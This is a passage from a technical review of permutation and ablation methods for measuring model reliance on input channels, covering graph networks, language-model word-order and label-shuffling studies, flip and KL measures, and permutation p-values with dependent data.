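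MUTAG contains small molecules, and the task is to predict which of them cause mutations. Networks trained with random edges or a complete graph were as accurate as those trained with the real chemical bonds, and only removing the edges lowered accuracy. On AUROC, however, the real bonds beat all three alternatives. Replacing the atoms' features with identifiers made no detectable difference on either metric, so Coupette and colleagues class the features as uninformative. But random features did worse. An identifier may reveal a molecule's size or the order in which the file lists its atoms, so the lack of a detectable difference doesn't show that node information is unnecessary.

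Coupette and colleagues add a measure that needs neither labels nor training. It compares how far apart two nodes are in the graph with how far apart their features are, after scaling each set of distances to a maximum of 1:

complementarity = average of |graph distance − feature distance| over all pairs of nodes

A high value means the two channels describe the nodes differently. A related score, diversity, is 0 when all the nodes in a channel are identical or equally far apart, and 1 when the average distance is half the maximum. ENZYMES scores 0.38 for its edges and 0.66 for its features, while MUTAG scores 0.51 and 0.76. Partly because of these scores, the researchers recommend retiring ENZYMES but keeping MUTAG's molecules and finding a better task for them.

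### Why noise can beat permuted features

Azizpour, Navarro and Segarra ran a similar comparison on the eight data sets from their feature-selection experiment. They permuted all the features together, replaced them with Gaussian noise, or replaced the edges with the same number of random ones. They used an ordinary neural network for the condition without a graph. The table gives accuracy in percent.

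| Data set | Original | Permuted features | Noise features | Random graph | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.8 | 76.5 | 82.9 | 37.0 | 74.2 |
| CiteSeer | 74.4 | 63.3 | 67.4 | 35.1 | 70.0 |
| PubMed | 88.9 | 47.4 | 76.2 | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Photo | 94.0 | 66.8 | 89.9 | 30.5 | 88.7 |
| Computers | 90.6 | 51.1 | 85.5 | 37.6 | 81.6 |
| Cornell | 74.6 | 43.8 | 49.2 | 67.6 | 78.9 |
| Texas | 82.7 | 53.0 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 82.7 |
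| Wisconsin | 82.8 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 78.4 | 83.6 |

In the appendix, the three researchers describe one training procedure for all the conditions. In each of five runs, they split the nodes at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, trained for 400 or 800 rounds, and reported test accuracy at the round with the best validation accuracy. This implies that they trained a new network for each condition, and the noise results are very strong evidence that they did, because a network trained on real words could hardly classify 83% of Cora's papers correctly from random numbers.

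A network retrained on noise can still predict the topics of test papers, because the noise identifies each paper, as the shuffled features did on NELL. Cora has 1,433 feature columns. If the noise has as many, the dot product of a node's noise vector with itself is about 1,433, while its dot product with another node's vector typically has a magnitude of about 38. The network can therefore recognise each training paper by its noise and memorise its topic. A test paper has about four links, roughly three of them to training papers. When the network averages over these neighbours, it in effect retrieves their topics, which usually match the test paper's.

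Retraining on noise gave better results than retraining on permuted features on all eight data sets, although the difference on Wisconsin was negligible. The three researchers explain this with their error bound, which grows when nodes of the same class have very different features. Permuted features still differ strongly between topics, so shuffling gives many papers words typical of the wrong topic.

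But by that reasoning, noise should do worse on Cora. A Cora paper contains about 18 of the 1,433 words, so the feature vectors of two papers are at most around 6 apart, whereas two noise vectors are about 54 apart. A better explanation may be that permuted features don't identify individual papers well. Papers on one topic share many words, so their vectors are hard to tell apart, and after the shuffle these similar vectors belong to papers on unrelated topics. On PubMed, which has 19,717 papers and only 500 columns, the network with permuted features reached 47%, compared with 40% from always guessing the largest class.

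The edge columns differ even more. On PubMed, random edges lowered accuracy by 21.8 points, and removing the edges lowered it by 0.2. The first drop comes mostly from averaging over the wrong papers, which a GCN can't avoid even after retraining. The second shows that the citations add almost nothing to the words. But the citations are informative by themselves, since a network given noise as features reached 76%.

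Noise features can also help locate the source of a difference between two model designs. In *When Design Rules Break*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) predicted the gender of students in Facebook friendship networks from five US colleges. Friends' genders are almost no help in predicting a student's own, but models that summed over friends still beat models that averaged over them by 7 to 10 points at four of the colleges. At Amherst, for example, summing scored 77.5% and averaging scored 68.3%.

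When Sharma and Sharma replaced the students' demographic attributes with Gaussian noise, the gap between the two designs widened by 50–106% at the three colleges where they could run the test. They conclude that the advantage of summing comes from the pattern of friendships. The wider gap doesn't show how much either design relied on the attributes, because it could widen if the better network improved or if the worse one deteriorated.

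### Using edges when ignoring them would be better

The ENZYMES result is odd, because a network that receives useless edges should be able to ignore them. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, studied why this fails. Their network computes each node's new vector as

hᵢ′ = σ( W₁hᵢ + W₂ Σ hⱼ + b )

where the sum covers the node's neighbours. Setting W₂ to zero switches off the edges. Any solution that the network can learn without edges is therefore also open to it with edges, and a lower accuracy with edges means that training failed to find it.

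Researchers trained the same architecture with and without edges on three tasks. In the first, which they constructed, the label depended only on the sum of the node features, and the edges were random. The network scored 97.5% without edges and 94.5% with them. It also did better without edges on ENZYMES and on Proteins, another set of molecules. In a larger comparison on ENZYMES, the network with edges scored 58.2%, while a model that treats the nodes as an unordered set scored 64.2%.

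The cause lies in how training chooses among solutions that fit the data equally well. For a simplified one-layer network that adds up all its nodes, the output is

w₁·Σ xᵢ + w₂·Σ dᵢxᵢ

where dᵢ is the number of links of node i. If every node has r links, this equals (w₁ + r·w₂)·Σ xᵢ, and many pairs of weights give the same output. Gradient descent, the standard training method, tends towards the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues show is w₂ = r·w₁.

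Suppose r is 5 and the task needs a combined weight of 26. A model that ignores the edges has w₁ = 26 and w₂ = 0, with a sum of squares of 676. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5 also give 26, but their sum of squares is 26. Training therefore favours a solution that puts most of its weight on the neighbours, even though the edges are unrelated to the label.

This does no harm until the edges change. With these weights, a node with d links counts 1 + 5d times. In a star of 20 nodes, where 19 are linked only to the centre, the centre counts 96 times and each of the others 6 times, so a single node supplies almost half the total. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained a network on graphs with five links per node and tested it, without retraining, on other graphs labelled by the same rule:

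| Edges in the test graphs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 or 15 links per node | 100% |
| Random | 100% |
| A few hubs, sparse | 98.0% |
| A few hubs, dense | 93.2% |
| Star | 75.9% |

This is in effect a fixed-model test of the edges, and it separates reliance from usefulness. The edges were useless for the task, but the network relied on them enough to lose 24 points on star graphs. Testing only random edges would have revealed no reliance, because random graphs of this kind give every node a similar number of links.

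Better results without edges also don't prove that the edges are uninformative, because the edges may hold information that the network didn't manage to use. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues added links between poorly connected nodes to even out the degrees, and marked the new links so that the network could tell them from the originals. This improved the average result for all four designs on all 11 data sets. On Proteins, one design scored 73.1% with the original edges, below the 74.1% of the model without edges, but 75.5% with the added links.

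### The range of reliance among equally good models

Many models can perform a task about equally well while relying on different inputs. Suppose again that y = x₁ + x₂ + e, where the inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and the noise e has variance 1. The models c·x₁ + (2 − c)·x₂ differ only in how they divide the weight between the two inputs.

| c | Model | Loss | Reliance on x₁ (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
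| 0.5 | 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 1.05 | 5.1 |

The models' losses are within 5% of each other, but permuting x₁ multiplies the loss by about 1.5 in the first model and by five in the last. Small differences in the training data or the random starting weights could determine which of these models an analyst tests.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici therefore propose reporting a range. The analyst picks a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and considers every model f in the class whose loss is at most the reference loss plus ε. The range, which they call model class reliance, runs from

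lowest reliance = min over these f of (switched loss of f / original loss of f)

to the corresponding maximum. Finding the two ends is an optimisation problem, which they solve for several common classes, including linear models.

They applied this to the COMPAS recidivism scores from Broward County. In their substitute model, the ratio was 1.09 for race and sex and 2.78 for age, prior offences and type of charge. Among all models in their class that reproduced the scores nearly as well, the first ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.56 and the second from 1.77 to 3.61.

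The lower ends show how much models in this class must rely on each set of inputs to perform the task well. A value of 1.00 means that some model can reproduce the scores nearly as well without relying on race or sex. A value of 1.77 means that no comparably accurate model in the class can do without age, prior offences and the charge. Retraining without race and sex would lead to a similar conclusion about those two inputs.

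The upper ends matter for judging a model that nobody outside the company can inspect. The substitute model's ratio of 1.09 suggests that COMPAS hardly uses race and sex, but permuting race and sex can raise the error of another model that fits the scores about as well by as much as 56%. Retraining can't reveal this upper end, because it shows only that a good model without the two inputs exists, and the company may be using a different one.

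## Why can a small drop hide reliance?

A model can depend entirely on a set of channels yet lose no accuracy when an analyst permutes any one of them. This happens when the channels carry the same information, and the intact ones make up for the corrupted one. Accuracy can also stay the same while many individual predictions change.

### Three copies and two coins

Suppose the label is 0 or 1 equally often, and three channels each hold an exact copy of it. The model takes a majority vote of the three.

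| Copies permuted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 100% |
| Two, each with its own shuffle | 75% |
| Two, with the same shuffle | 50% |

Suppose a model predicts a balanced binary label by majority vote over three channels, each an exact copy of the label. Shuffling one channel leaves the other two correct, so the vote doesn't change. Each channel therefore has a permutation score of zero, although the model uses only these three channels. Conditional scores are also zero, as they are for any exact copy. If the analyst shuffles two channels separately, each is wrong half the time, and the vote fails only when both are wrong, in a quarter of cases. If the two channels share a shuffle, they always match and decide the vote, so the model does no better than guessing.

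*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes as an axiom that merging redundant features should leave an explanation unchanged. For example, recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit shouldn't make temperature look more or less important. Permuting one channel at a time breaks this axiom, because three copies of the label score 0 each, while a single copy would score 50 points.

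The drops from permuting each channel separately can also add up to more than the model's total accuracy above chance. Suppose a model has learned the rule from the earlier example, in which the label is 1 only when two coin tosses differ. Permuting either coin lowers its accuracy from 100% to 50%, because a random toss matches the other coin half the time. The two drops add up to 100 points, although the model was only 50 points above chance.

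### Permuting channels in combination

The remedy in both cases is to permute channels together as well as alone, and to compare the results:

excess = joint drop − sum of the separate drops

When two of the three copies are shuffled independently, the excess is 25 − (0 + 0) = 25 points. A positive excess suggests that the channels can substitute for each other. For the coins, the excess is 50 − (50 + 50) = −50 points, and a negative excess suggests that the model needs the channels together. Shapley values, which average over all combinations of channels, would give each copy 16.7 points and each coin 25.

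With k channels there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to permute, which is 7 for three channels, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. Testing only single channels and pairs reduces the number for twenty channels to 210, but it misses redundancy that shows only when three or more channels are permuted together. If a model takes a majority vote of five identical channels, permuting any two still leaves its accuracy at 100%.

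Permuting each channel alone, and then all the channels except one, takes only 2k tests. Keeping one of the three copies intact while shuffling the others separately raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, which shows that the model uses that copy. Keeping one coin intact doesn't raise accuracy, but permuting one coin alone already showed that the model uses it. Both tests can still miss some reliance. If the first coin came in three copies and the model took their majority before comparing it with the second coin, neither test would show an effect for any single copy.

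Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, report an experiment in which even testing pairs reveals almost nothing. They collected the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote in ten attempts at each of 30 competition mathematics problems. They altered this text, returned it to the model and made the model answer immediately. With the question and reasoning intact, its accuracy was 91.3%.

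| Alteration | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Question removed | −2.0 |
| Lines of reasoning shuffled | −0.4 |
| Letters masked, leaving numbers and symbols | +4.7 |
| Question removed, lines shuffled | 0.0 |
| Question removed, letters masked | +1.5 |
| Letters masked, lines shuffled | −0.7 |
| All three | −37.3 |

The paper calls the question dispensable because removing it lowers the score by at most 2 points, and not at all when the lines are also shuffled. But when the letters are masked and the lines are shuffled, removing the question lowers the score by another 36.6 points. The question, the prose and the order of the lines probably each help the model find the answer among the numbers, and any one of them is nearly enough.

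### Level accuracy, different answers

Accuracy counts only the balance of gains and losses:

fall in accuracy = share of answers that go from right to wrong − share that go from wrong to right

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After the analyst permutes the images, 150 right answers become wrong, 140 wrong ones become right, and 60 change from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls by only 1 point, but 35% of the answers have changed, so a model can rely heavily on a channel that adds little to its accuracy.

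The share of changed answers is therefore a useful second measure. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) uses a version called "flips" to compare language models before and after compression. Flips include only changes between right and wrong answers. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the count by 19% on the HellaSwag benchmark and by 43% on the MMLU benchmark.

Even this measure misses changes in confidence. Many models assign a probability to every possible answer, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares these probabilities before and after corruption:

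D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y with the channel intact, q(y) is its probability with the channel corrupted, and the sum covers all the answers. The divergence is 0 if corruption leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is 0.33 for the earlier classifier, whose confidence in the right answer fell from 95% to 60%. In the example with three copies, suppose the model reports the share of votes as its probability. Permuting one copy then lowers that probability from 1 to 2/3 in half the cases, so the average divergence is 0.20, even though accuracy stays the same and no answers change.

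*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of changed decisions grows roughly as the square root of KL divergence, so four times the divergence means about twice as many changes. Among pairs of compressed models that came from the same original model and whose rates of changed decisions differed by at least 10%, ranking by KL was wrong in 0.2% of pairs tested on the same text and 8.1% of pairs tested on different texts. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, tracked changed decisions at a ratio close to one. If compression is a fair guide to corruption, KL is safer for comparing channels on one data set than for comparing data sets.

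The loss on each example is another sensitive measure. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) shuffled image features among 50,000 captions and compared each caption's loss with and without the shuffling. In every model, at least 98.6% of the captions became harder to predict. The captions came from the training data, so the result doesn't show how the models use new images.

A changed answer may also have nothing to do with the channel's content. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) finds that reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed most closed models' answers about as often as asking the identical question again. *MoGround* (2026) controls for the effect of a longer prompt. It takes questions that a model could answer from the image alone, adds a caption, and counts how many answers become wrong. In all seven models, the true caption made more answers wrong than a caption from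 another image, the same words in random order, or meaningless filler of the same length.

A changed answer also doesn't show that the model uses the channel correctly. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) uses pairs of examples in which a small edit turns harmful content into harmless content. It reports the share of pairs in which the prediction changes and the share in which both predictions are right. The difference between the two is the share of pairs in which the prediction changes in the wrong direction.

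*VisualFLIP* (2026) tests 24 models on pairs of images that differ in the detail that decides the answer. A model "collapses" when it repeats its answer after that detail has changed. GPT-5-mini answered both images correctly in 45.3% of pairs and had a collapse rate of 27.6%. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 52.5% and 18.4%. Across the 24 models, accuracy on pairs and the collapse rate varied independently.

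### The same answers from different evidence

A model can also keep its accuracy through further training while the evidence behind its answers changes. Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, studied vision-language models that learn a series of tasks one after another. For each example, they suppressed one channel at a time, such as the image, the question or the text recognised in a document, and measured the change in the output:

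Δₘ = average of D( p with channel m ‖ p without it ) + β × rise in loss

The average covers the tokens of the answer, and β sets the weight of the second term, which is zero if the loss falls. They then converted these values into shares that add up to 1:

rₘ = exp(Δₘ/τ) / Σₙ exp(Δₙ/τ)

A small τ exaggerates the differences between channels. Comparing the shares before and after further training shows whether the model's reliance has shifted.

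A common way to prevent forgetting is to train the updated model to match its earlier version's outputs. This reduced the average accuracy loss on old tasks from 3.41 points to 1.82. But among comparisons where accuracy hardly fell, 64.7% still showed a large shift in reliance. On examples that both versions answered correctly, the channel with the largest share of reliance changed in 35.9% of cases.

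Chen, Xiao and Tang then added a training penalty for such shifts. The 64.7% figure fell to 10.8%, and the 35.9% figure fell to 14.6%. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the penalty targets the quantity that the test measures. But final accuracy also improved, which the choice of measure doesn't guarantee.

Their measure gives each channel's share of the reliance but not the total amount, so a model that ignores both channels and a model that relies heavily and equally on both get the same shares, 0.5 and 0.5. Suppressing one channel at a time also misses redundancy, such as when a number appears in both the chart image and the recognised text.

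### Language models trained on shuffled words

Two well-known results about language models show how researchers can read too much into a small drop. The first comes from *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021). Sinha, Jia and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled. They then trained it further on specific tasks with ordinary sentences. On average, this model scored only 3.3 points below one trained on normal word order throughout. Even on PAWS, a paraphrase test designed to require word order, it scored 89.7%, against 94.5% for the other model.

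Sinha and colleagues concluded that such models succeed mostly by learning which words occur together, and that word order matters little in the first stage of training. The shuffle had preserved this co-occurrence information. Drawing words at random according to their overall frequency destroys it, and a model trained on such text scored 18 points below the normal one.

The model could also learn word order from the ordinary sentences in the second stage. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled those too, accuracy fell noticeably on all but two tasks. Their tests without a second stage also showed a large loss. In one, a model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb that was separated from its subject by another noun. Accuracy was 91.2% after normal training and 59.0% after shuffled training, which is not far above guessing.

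Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) that some word order had survived the shuffle. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces, and the earlier study had shuffled whole words before this split. The pieces of each word therefore stayed together in the right order, and the model could learn from this that nearby positions are related. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. Even shuffling the pieces left some information about word order, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

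A simple classifier was trained to tell from a model's internal signals which of two words came first in a normal sentence. It was right 65–72% of the time for the model trained on shuffled text, 80–82% for the normal model, and 50–53% for a model that received no position information.

On six harder tasks that depend more on context, shuffled training lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points. In one of them, WinoGrande, a model must identify what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. The dataset excludes examples that a model could solve from word associations. Accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost more than half its advantage over guessing.

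Later work explains why shuffling often does little harm to a trained model. Word order usually repeats information that the words already give, according to *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022). For example, a reader given "dog", "chewed" and "bone" knows that the dog did the chewing. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to guess the original order of shuffled sentences. When the guessed order replaced the original, performance on most tasks dropped little or not at all.

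Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, tested this explanation sentence by sentence. They trained a model to restore word order, and it was right 94.8% of the time on sentences like "Sam throws the rock" but only 50.6% on sentences like "Sam beats John". They then shuffled the words in test examples that RoBERTa had answered correctly. Its answers were more likely to stay the same when the original order was easier to recover, but the overall estimate is imprecise, with an interval that just includes zero. The effect was almost absent for judging whether a film review is positive and strong for answering yes/no questions about a passage.

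The same pattern appears at other scales. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) concludes that scrambling the letters inside words probably destroys little information. In the 2026 experiments on written reasoning, shuffling all the words lowered the accuracy of OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model, only from 78.0% to 77.7% on mathematics, but from 55.9% to 0.3% on programming. Shuffling words leaves a numerical answer intact but breaks a program, which depends on word order. Masking only the answer in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning lowered accuracy by 18 points. Chen, Liao and colleagues state that shuffling whole lines lowers accuracy by less than half a point in all three of their subjects, but their own figures for programming show losses of 2 to 10 points.

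### Random labels in prompt examples

The second result concerns prompts that contain worked examples, such as 16 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by another for a language model to label. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples' labels with random ones. Across 12 combinations of model and prediction method and up to 26 data sets, performance fell by 0 to 5 points. They concluded that correct labels are not required.

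After the replacement, the prompt still showed which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect, and that each text came with a label. Min and colleagues tested these separately. Using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly, and replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points.

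Averages hid larger effects on some data sets. Min and colleagues report a gap of nearly 14 points on a financial news data set with GPT-J, an open model. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply, analysed 17 data sets individually. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels that were wrong, so getting half the labels wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 points. On a hate speech data set, the difference between all correct and all wrong labels was about 80 points with GPT-J.

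The reply also found that labels mattered least on data sets where the model barely beat guessing. A small drop there is weak evidence that the model ignores the labels. Labels also had less effect when the model calculated how probable the text was given each label, a method that Min and colleagues used for many of their results.

Swapped labels follow a consistent but wrong rule, unlike random labels, which follow none. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) uses the two in separate tests because swapping tests whether a model can learn the new rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) swapped the labels in eight examples given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's average accuracy over eight data sets fell from 79.3% to 52.8%. On film reviews, it followed the swapped labels about half the time, so it neither ignored them nor fully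 adopted the new rule.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a model can rely on the set of labels, which random replacement leaves almost intact. Liu gave six small models eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models ranked "dog" above "cat" in at most 12% of cases, compared with 51–86% when the examples included both labels. Most of the models were close to guessing even with both labels, but on three other tasks the gap between the two conditions was 84 to 100 percentage points in each of the three models tested. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, four models gave those words 42–67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

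## How can a real drop be told from chance?

If a model is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same output for the same input, a single changed output shows that it depends on the corrupted channel, and no statistical test is needed. Models that sample their answers can respond differently to identical inputs, so the analyst has to fix the random seed or measure how much the outputs vary on intact inputs. Unchanged outputs don't prove that a model ignores the channel, because another shuffle might have moved a value across a threshold and changed the output.

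Statistics are needed to estimate the average drop on new data and to judge whether the pairing of the channel with the label matters. For example, a model that adds the last digit of a patient's record number to its prediction uses that digit, but swapping in another patient's digit would not make its predictions less accurate on average.

### Three sources of variation

A permutation score depends on the random shuffle, the test examples, and the training run that produced the model. Repeating the shuffle reduces only the variation from shuffling.

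In the linear example from the first section, the outcome is 2a + b + e, the model is 2a + b, and permuting b raises the loss by 2 on average. If b and e are normally distributed, the variance of the score is about 12/n + 8/(nK), where n is the number of test examples and K is the number of shuffles.

| Test examples | Shuffles averaged | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.26 |
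| 300 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 1,200 | 10 | 0.10 |

After ten shuffles, more shuffling achieves almost nothing, while four times as many test examples halve the uncertainty.

The ± value that software prints may reflect only the variation between shuffles. In its diabetes example, scikit-learn prints the importance score of one blood measurement as 0.204 ± 0.050. The 0.050 is the standard deviation across 30 shuffles for one trained model and one set of patients, so it doesn't show how much the score would change with other patients or another training run. The standard error of the average over the shuffles is smaller, about 0.050/√30 = 0.009.

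Whether the training run matters depends on the claim. An auditor testing a bank's model needs only that model. A researcher making a claim about a training method has to train several models, as Coupette and colleagues did when they compared distributions of 100 results in their graph audits. *xplainfi* supports both kinds of analysis. For the second, it splits the data repeatedly into training and test sets, then applies a corrected t-test by Nadeau and Bengio. The correction is necessary because the training sets overlap, so the scores aren't independent. It replaces the usual factor 1/K in the variance of an average over K splits with

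1/K + (test examples / training examples)

This nearly doubles the standard error with 25 splits and 90% of the data used for training, a combination that *xplainfi* cites as recommended.

### Calculating a p-value from shuffles

A null hypothesis is an assumption that the effect under study is absent. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. For a plain permutation test, the null hypothesis is that the channel's values are exchangeable among the examples, so the original order is as likely as any shuffled one.

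The analyst scores the model on the original data and on B shuffled versions, and counts the number b of shuffled versions on which it does at least as well as on the original. Then

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

If the null hypothesis is true, the original is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top b + 1 is p = (b + 1)/(B + 1). With B = 99 and b = 0, p is 0.01, the lowest value that 99 shuffles can give. With b = 4, p is 0.05. If the model ignores the channel, every shuffle ties with the original, so b = 99 and p = 1.

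Many analysts leave out the added ones and calculate b/B, which can be zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives (results that look significant although the null hypothesis is true). With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, b/B counts as significant when b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%. The error is worse with many tests. If an analyst tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has an effect. No correction for multiple testing can remove them, because zero is below every threshold.

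*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves, under general conditions, that the formula with the added ones is exact if all the shuffles are distinct and none reproduces the original order. Independent random shuffles can repeat, which makes the formula slightly too cautious. This matters only when there are few possible orders, such as the 120 orders of five patients.

A big enough test set makes even a trivial drop significant, so a low p-value doesn't mean that the drop is large. It also doesn't always mean that the channel is informative about the label. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, point out that the null hypothesis of plain permutation is that the channel is independent of both the label and the other inputs, taken together. In Ewald and colleagues' earlier example, the model x₁ − x₂ receives two identical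 inputs unrelated to the label. On a reasonably large test set, the model would score better on the original data than on any of 99 shuffled copies, for a p-value of 0.01. Rejecting the null hypothesis is correct because x₁ is related to x₂, but x₁ doesn't help to predict the label.

### Designs for other null hypotheses

Changing what is shuffled changes the hypothesis.

| Replacement | New model trained? | Null hypothesis |
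|---|---|---|
| One channel, shuffled among all examples | No | The channel is unrelated to the label and the other channels |
| Labels, shuffled among all examples | Yes | The labels are unrelated to the inputs |
| Each feature, shuffled separately within each class | Yes | The features are independent of one another within each class |
| One channel, replaced by knockoffs | No | The model does no better with the real channel than with the knockoffs |

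*Permutation importance* (Altmann, Toloşi and colleagues, 2010) addresses a bias in random forests, which tend to favour categorical features with many categories. A feature such as a postcode can therefore get a high score without being informative. The method shuffles the labels, trains a new model, scores every feature, and repeats. This gives each feature its own set of "null importances" to compare with its real score. If the postcode scores 0.03 in the real model but often reaches 0.04 with shuffled labels, chance could explain its score. A yes/no feature with a lower score of 0.02 may still be significant if its null importances never exceed 0.005.

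Ewald and colleagues note that the procedure also works with other importance measures and preserves the relations among the features. But it requires training a new model for every shuffle. It also breaks the label's link to all the features at once, so a feature that merely correlates with a useful one can appear significant. In the earlier hospital example, the complication rate could be significant even if it adds no information beyond the severity of patients' illnesses.

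**Features shuffled within classes.** Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, also shuffle labels to test whether a classifier has found any real class structure. In their second test, they shuffle each feature separately among examples of the same class to check whether the classifier uses the dependence between features. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, the two coins always differ when the label is 1. Shuffling each coin's column within each class makes all four combinations of heads and tails equally common in both classes, so a classifier trained on the shuffled data gets 50% accuracy instead of 100%.

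If instead each feature equals the label plus its own independent noise, the shuffle makes no systematic difference. So a high p-value can mean that the features are independent within each class, or that they are dependent but the classifier doesn't use the dependence. To apply the test to whole channels, the analyst shuffles each channel's columns together. For example, shuffling photographs among questions with the same answer would test whether a model uses any link between photograph and question that the answer doesn't already explain.

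**Knockoffs.** Watson and Wright's test, the conditional predictive impact, replaces a channel with knockoffs, the synthetic copies that keep its relation to the other inputs. For each held-out example i, the analyst calculates

Δᵢ = loss with the knockoff − loss with the real value

and tests whether the average is above zero:

t = average of Δ / (s/√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of examples. If 400 examples have an average difference of 0.05 and s is 0.4, then t is 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.006. For small samples, Watson and Wright instead swap the two losses at random within each example and count how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one.

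Watson and Wright simulated 10,000 data sets of 1,000 examples, with ten correlated features, and tested linear models, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. At a 5% threshold, the test had a false-positive rate of about 5% for an irrelevant feature with all four. A rival measure, which divides a model's R² among the features, had rates of up to 100% with random forests. However, the simulation favoured the knockoffs, because the features were normally distributed and the knockoff generator was designed for such data. They acknowledge that poor knockoffs or a badly specified model can invalidate the test.

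Reyero Lobo and colleagues raise another problem with these tests. If a model ignores a feature completely, every Δᵢ is zero, and t is 0/0. If it almost ignores the feature, both the average and its standard error are tiny, and the normal approximation behind the test fails. They correct the variance estimate to control the false-positive rate. They also cite evidence that plain permutation produces too many false positives when inputs are highly correlated and the hypothesis is that a feature adds nothing to the others.

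### Days, patients and linked nodes

Consecutive days aren't exchangeable, because shuffling them destroys the resemblance between today's temperature and yesterday's. The same goes for neighbouring places on a map, repeated scans of one patient, and linked nodes in a network.

Suppose x and y are unrelated daily series, each with a correlation of 0.9 between one day and the next. A model uses x as its prediction of y and is tested on a long stretch of days with squared error as the loss. Shuffling x changes the loss only through the sum of the daily products of x and y. In the original order, this sum varies about three times as much by chance as it does among shuffles, because runs of high values in the two series can coincide. The original order therefore often has a lower loss than 95% of the shuffles, even though x is useless for predicting y.

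| What the analyst shuffles | False-positive rate at a threshold of 5% |
|---|---|
| Single days | 30% |
| Blocks of 10 days | 10% |
| Blocks of 30 days | 7% |

Block permutation moves whole stretches of days together, so most neighbouring days remain neighbours. Blocks must be much longer than the period over which the values stay correlated, and they don't help with a trend that spans the whole data set.

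Lee and Ogburn (2019) give an extreme case in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*. One coin toss determines whether x rises or falls steadily through the sample, and a second does the same for y. The two variables are independent, but every sample shows a strong positive or negative association. Over many samples these associations average out to zero, unlike in confounding, where an unmeasured common cause biases the association in the same direction in every sample. A fresh, independent sample is therefore a good check.

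Lee and Ogburn argue that social ties can have a similar, milder effect. Friends and relatives may already share traits, or may pass habits and infections to each other. The Framingham Heart Study, which follows residents of one Massachusetts town, includes nearly a quarter of the town's population and several members each from more than 1,500 extended families. More than 3,000 papers in leading medical journals have used its data, mostly with methods that assume people are independent of one another. Lee and Ogburn tested several influential papers for network dependence, and their results suggest that some reported associations may be spurious.

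Restricted permutation adapts the shuffle to dependence among the data. Suppose 20 patients have ten scans each. If the channel and the label hardly vary within a patient, the data contain about 20 independent cases, not 200, and the analyst should exchange complete sets of ten scans between patients. Shuffling scans within each patient tests whether the model benefits from differences among that patient's scans, so it can't test a channel that is constant for each patient, such as blood type. Similarly, with map data, the analyst can move whole regions.

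Restricting the shuffle leaves fewer possible orders. Four patients can be arranged in only 24 ways, so p can't fall below 1/24, or 0.042, however many scans each patient has.

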